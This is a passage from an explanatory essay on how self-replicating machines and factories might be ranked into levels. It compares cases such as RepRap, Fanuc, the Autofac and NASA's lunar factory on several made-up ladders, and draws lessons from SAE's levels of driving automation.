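Machines may not follow the same rule as animals. Biologists explain the quarter-power rule by the branching networks that carry supplies through a body. For machines, Freitas and Merkle mention an argument for a one-third power. This fits Carl Feynman's assumption that an Autofac, at a fifth of the length of an ordinary machine shop, would be five times as fast. Under the quarter-power rule, it would be only 3.3 times as fast, and a copy would take seven and a half weeks instead of five.

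The Johns Hopkins robot is the best example of why the levels should not depend on speed. Freitas and Merkle point out that replication time also depends on how many parts there are, how neatly they are laid out, and how much of the processing and control happens outside the robot. The robot is fast because people did nearly all the work in advance. If speed counted, designers could raise a machine's level just by giving it parts that were closer to finished.

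Speed still matters, because over ten years a system that doubles every year grows a thousandfold, while one that needs 54 years hasn't finished its first copy. It would therefore help to state the replication time next to a level. Without speed as an axis, the self-sufficient industry ranks above the Johns Hopkins robot on every remaining axis, as one would expect. The Autofac's only remaining advantage over NASA's factory is that its robot is more general.

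### Three possible ladders

Ranking the cases by a single question produces a single ladder. The three examples below are made up for this comparison, and nobody uses them as standards.

| Step | By stage of production | By people still needed | By distance from existing industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines assemble or move parts made elsewhere | People do or steer most of the work | The site is surrounded by existing suppliers |
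| 2 | Machines make some of the parts | Machines do most of the work, with daily help from people | An isolated site on Earth gets regular deliveries |
| 3 | Machines make most parts and assemble the copy | People supervise or help when machines get stuck | A site on the Moon gets regular shipments |
| 4 | Machines start from ore or soil | Nobody takes part during copying | A site on the Moon needs little or nothing after the first delivery |

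The cases would rank roughly as follows on these ladders. Metzger and colleagues' plan appears twice because it changes so much between its first generation and its last.

| Case | Stage of production | People still needed | Distance from existing industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH's plant | 1 | 1 (probably) | 1 |
| Johns Hopkins robot | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| RepRap | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fanuc's factories | 2 | 2 | 1 |
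| Autofac on Baffin Island | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Metzger and colleagues, generation 1.0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Metzger and colleagues, generation 6.0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| NASA's lunar factory | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SpaceX's lunar factories | None | Unknown | 3 |
| Self-sufficient industry on Earth | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The Johns Hopkins robot is at the top of the second ladder and the bottom of the other two. The self-sufficient industry is at the top of the first two but the bottom of the third, because it would take over mines and factories that already exist. SpaceX's factories are not on the first ladder, because SpaceX hasn't said they would copy anything, but they are near the top of the third.

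Five cases do form a ladder: UBTECH's plant, RepRap, Fanuc's factories, the Autofac and NASA's factory. Each ranks at least as high as the one before it on all three scales. But adding a fourth scale, for generality, would break this order at the first step, because UBTECH's humanoids can do more kinds of work than a RepRap. It would also break the order at the last step, between the Autofac and NASA's factory.

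The second ladder also depends on counting only the people who take part while the copying goes on. If it included everyone who made the supplies, the Johns Hopkins robot would drop from step 4 to step 1. The Autofac would drop too, since people make its steel and chips. NASA's factory would stay where it is, as long as it really could make everything itself.

### Why are the middle steps missing?

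Two things are missing between Fanuc's factories and NASA's: machines that would fill the gap, and agreed names for the steps.

To get from robot arms that build robot arms to robots that could build a factory on the Moon, engineers would need to add at least five abilities: extracting metals, making chips, making all the production machinery, supplying energy, and building and repairing everything without people. They could add these five in 120 orders, and there are 30 possible combinations between having none of them and having all. Some orders make little sense, such as adding the ability to make the machinery last of all. But even if only a few are practical, there are many possible middle steps and no obvious reason to name one set of them. This seems to be the main reason nobody has agreed on levels.

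Disagreement about where to draw a system's boundary also makes the cases hard to compare. The Autofac makes none of its own materials. Of its 60 kilograms of supplies, all but about 1.2 kilograms are steel, lubricant and cutting fluid. If delivered steel counts as raw material, and all of the 1.2 kilograms ended up in the 50-kilogram copy, the Autofac would make nearly 98% of the copy's mass itself. The boundary is harder to draw for a whole industry. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the moderator, Clara Collier, said it was very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy.

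A bare percentage can therefore be impossible to check. According to Freitas and Merkle, the computer scientist Raj Reddy in 1995 listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the challenges that would be within reach in twenty years. Without knowing what the 95% counts, nobody can tell whether engineers met the target. People might place the same machine at different levels for the same reason, but this doesn't rule out levels, because a definition could fix the boundary.

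Secrecy is a weaker explanation. It accounts for many of the unknowns in the table. UBTECH, for example, doesn't publish how many people work at its plant. Freitas and Merkle describe an earlier case, a tyre factory that Michelin opened in France in 1994 with only fifty workers. The factory was so automated that rivals rushed to study the patents, but Michelin wouldn't reveal how many tyres it could make. Secrecy doesn't account for the missing steps, however, because NASA and the RepRap project published their designs in great detail and no levels came of it.

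People also want levels for different purposes. Someone planning a lunar base needs to know how many tonnes to ship. A factory owner wants to know how much the machines would save in wages. Cotra wants to know how many people AI systems still need, and thinks milestones short of full self-sufficiency will be more useful for making policy. Even people with the same purpose can prefer different signs of progress. Lee would watch for humanoids, while Cotra would count any machine that took over a task. These different purposes could justify several ladders, but they don't explain why no group has yet agreed on one of its own.

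The lack of machines in the middle has a simpler cause. Few people have tried to build any. Freitas and Merkle note that large replicators take great effort to design and build, while small devices that assemble themselves from a few simple parts have been "remarkably easy" to make. So the large replicators exist only as drawings.

The economics also discourage anyone from starting. Growing a factory a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, which Freitas and Merkle estimate would take 2 to 20 years for large machines. Investors usually want their money back in 3 to 5 years. The owner might also have to pay skilled people to steer the machines the whole time, and could end up with a nearly obsolete factory. AI that could replace those people would weaken this objection, but investors would still have to wait. Konrad Zuse, who gave up his own attempt, said the idea had met with "complete opposition".

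A plan already exists for at least one middle step. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes how Alex Ellery's machines might at first receive finished circuits, actuators and sensors from Earth and install them automatically. A machine that did this and printed the rest of its structure would fall between RepRap and the Autofac on the first ladder.

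### Levels by agreement

Car engineers faced a similar problem with automated driving, and a committee solved it by choosing levels. SAE International, an engineering organisation that sets vehicle standards, first published the levels in 2014. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the driving |
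| 1 | The system steers or controls the speed, and a person does the rest |
| 2 | The system does both, while a person watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | The system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked |
| 4 | The system does all the driving under certain conditions and can reach a safe state without help |
| 5 | The system can drive anywhere that a typical skilled driver could |

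SAE International chose its levels of driving automation rather than deriving them from measurements of cars, and it calls them "a convention based upon reasoned agreement". Two rival schemes already existed, one from the American road safety agency and one from a German research institute. SAE's committee largely adopted the German one and added a sixth level.

SAE International acknowledges that its levels also combine two separate measures on one scale, how much of the driving a system does and where it can do it. Driverless airport shuttles have been at Level 4 for decades because they run on enclosed tracks, but a Level 3 car in open traffic and bad weather needs far better technology. Like the shuttles, the Johns Hopkins robot works without help only because people have prepared its surroundings. SAE addresses the problem by stating the conditions along with the level.

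People could agree on levels of this kind for self-replication too, even without natural dividing points. But a committee would have much more to settle, because driving is one task that either a person or a system is doing at any moment, while making a robot involves thousands of tasks and parts from many suppliers.

One well-known fault of the driving levels is that people read them as a ladder. SAE International states that the numbers don't rank the systems by merit, sophistication or order of arrival, and that no system can be at Level 2.5. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued in Technology and Society, before the 2021 version of the levels, that people don't understand numbered categories this way. Engineers have found that Level 3 may be harder to build than Level 4, because a person who has stopped paying attention is bad at taking over suddenly.

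Stayton and Stilgoe also object that the levels of driving automation leave out most of a vehicle's surroundings. The minivans that Waymo tested on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles at Heathrow Airport were both called Level 4, though they had little in common. Stayton and Stilgoe think levels work better where the surroundings are tightly controlled, as on railways, which have four grades of automation. By the same reasoning, levels for lunar industry alone might work better than levels that also cover RepRap.

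A more serious fault is that manufacturers choose their own level. SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level, because it reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes the resulting "Level 2 loophole". Many American state laws on automated vehicles apply only at Level 3 and above, so a company can avoid them by putting a person in charge of a nearly driverless car and calling it Level 2.

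Carmakers also advertise "Level 2+", which SAE's rules forbid. Safe Autonomy's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes accepting the term and defining it by whether the car can turn at junctions or use motorway exits. Definitions can be revised, and *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how SAE's standard began with technical terms and later expanded to cover human roles, vehicle fleets and remote assistance.

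Despite these faults, governments use the levels. China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles takes effect in July 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. Officials will check this with company assessments, safety reviews and tests, which provide evidence of safety that the levels don't.

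That evidence would matter even more for self-replication. Under SAE's rules, a test car designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it. If levels of self-replication also followed design intent, NASA's 1980 factory design would outrank every machine in operation, although nobody has built any part of it.
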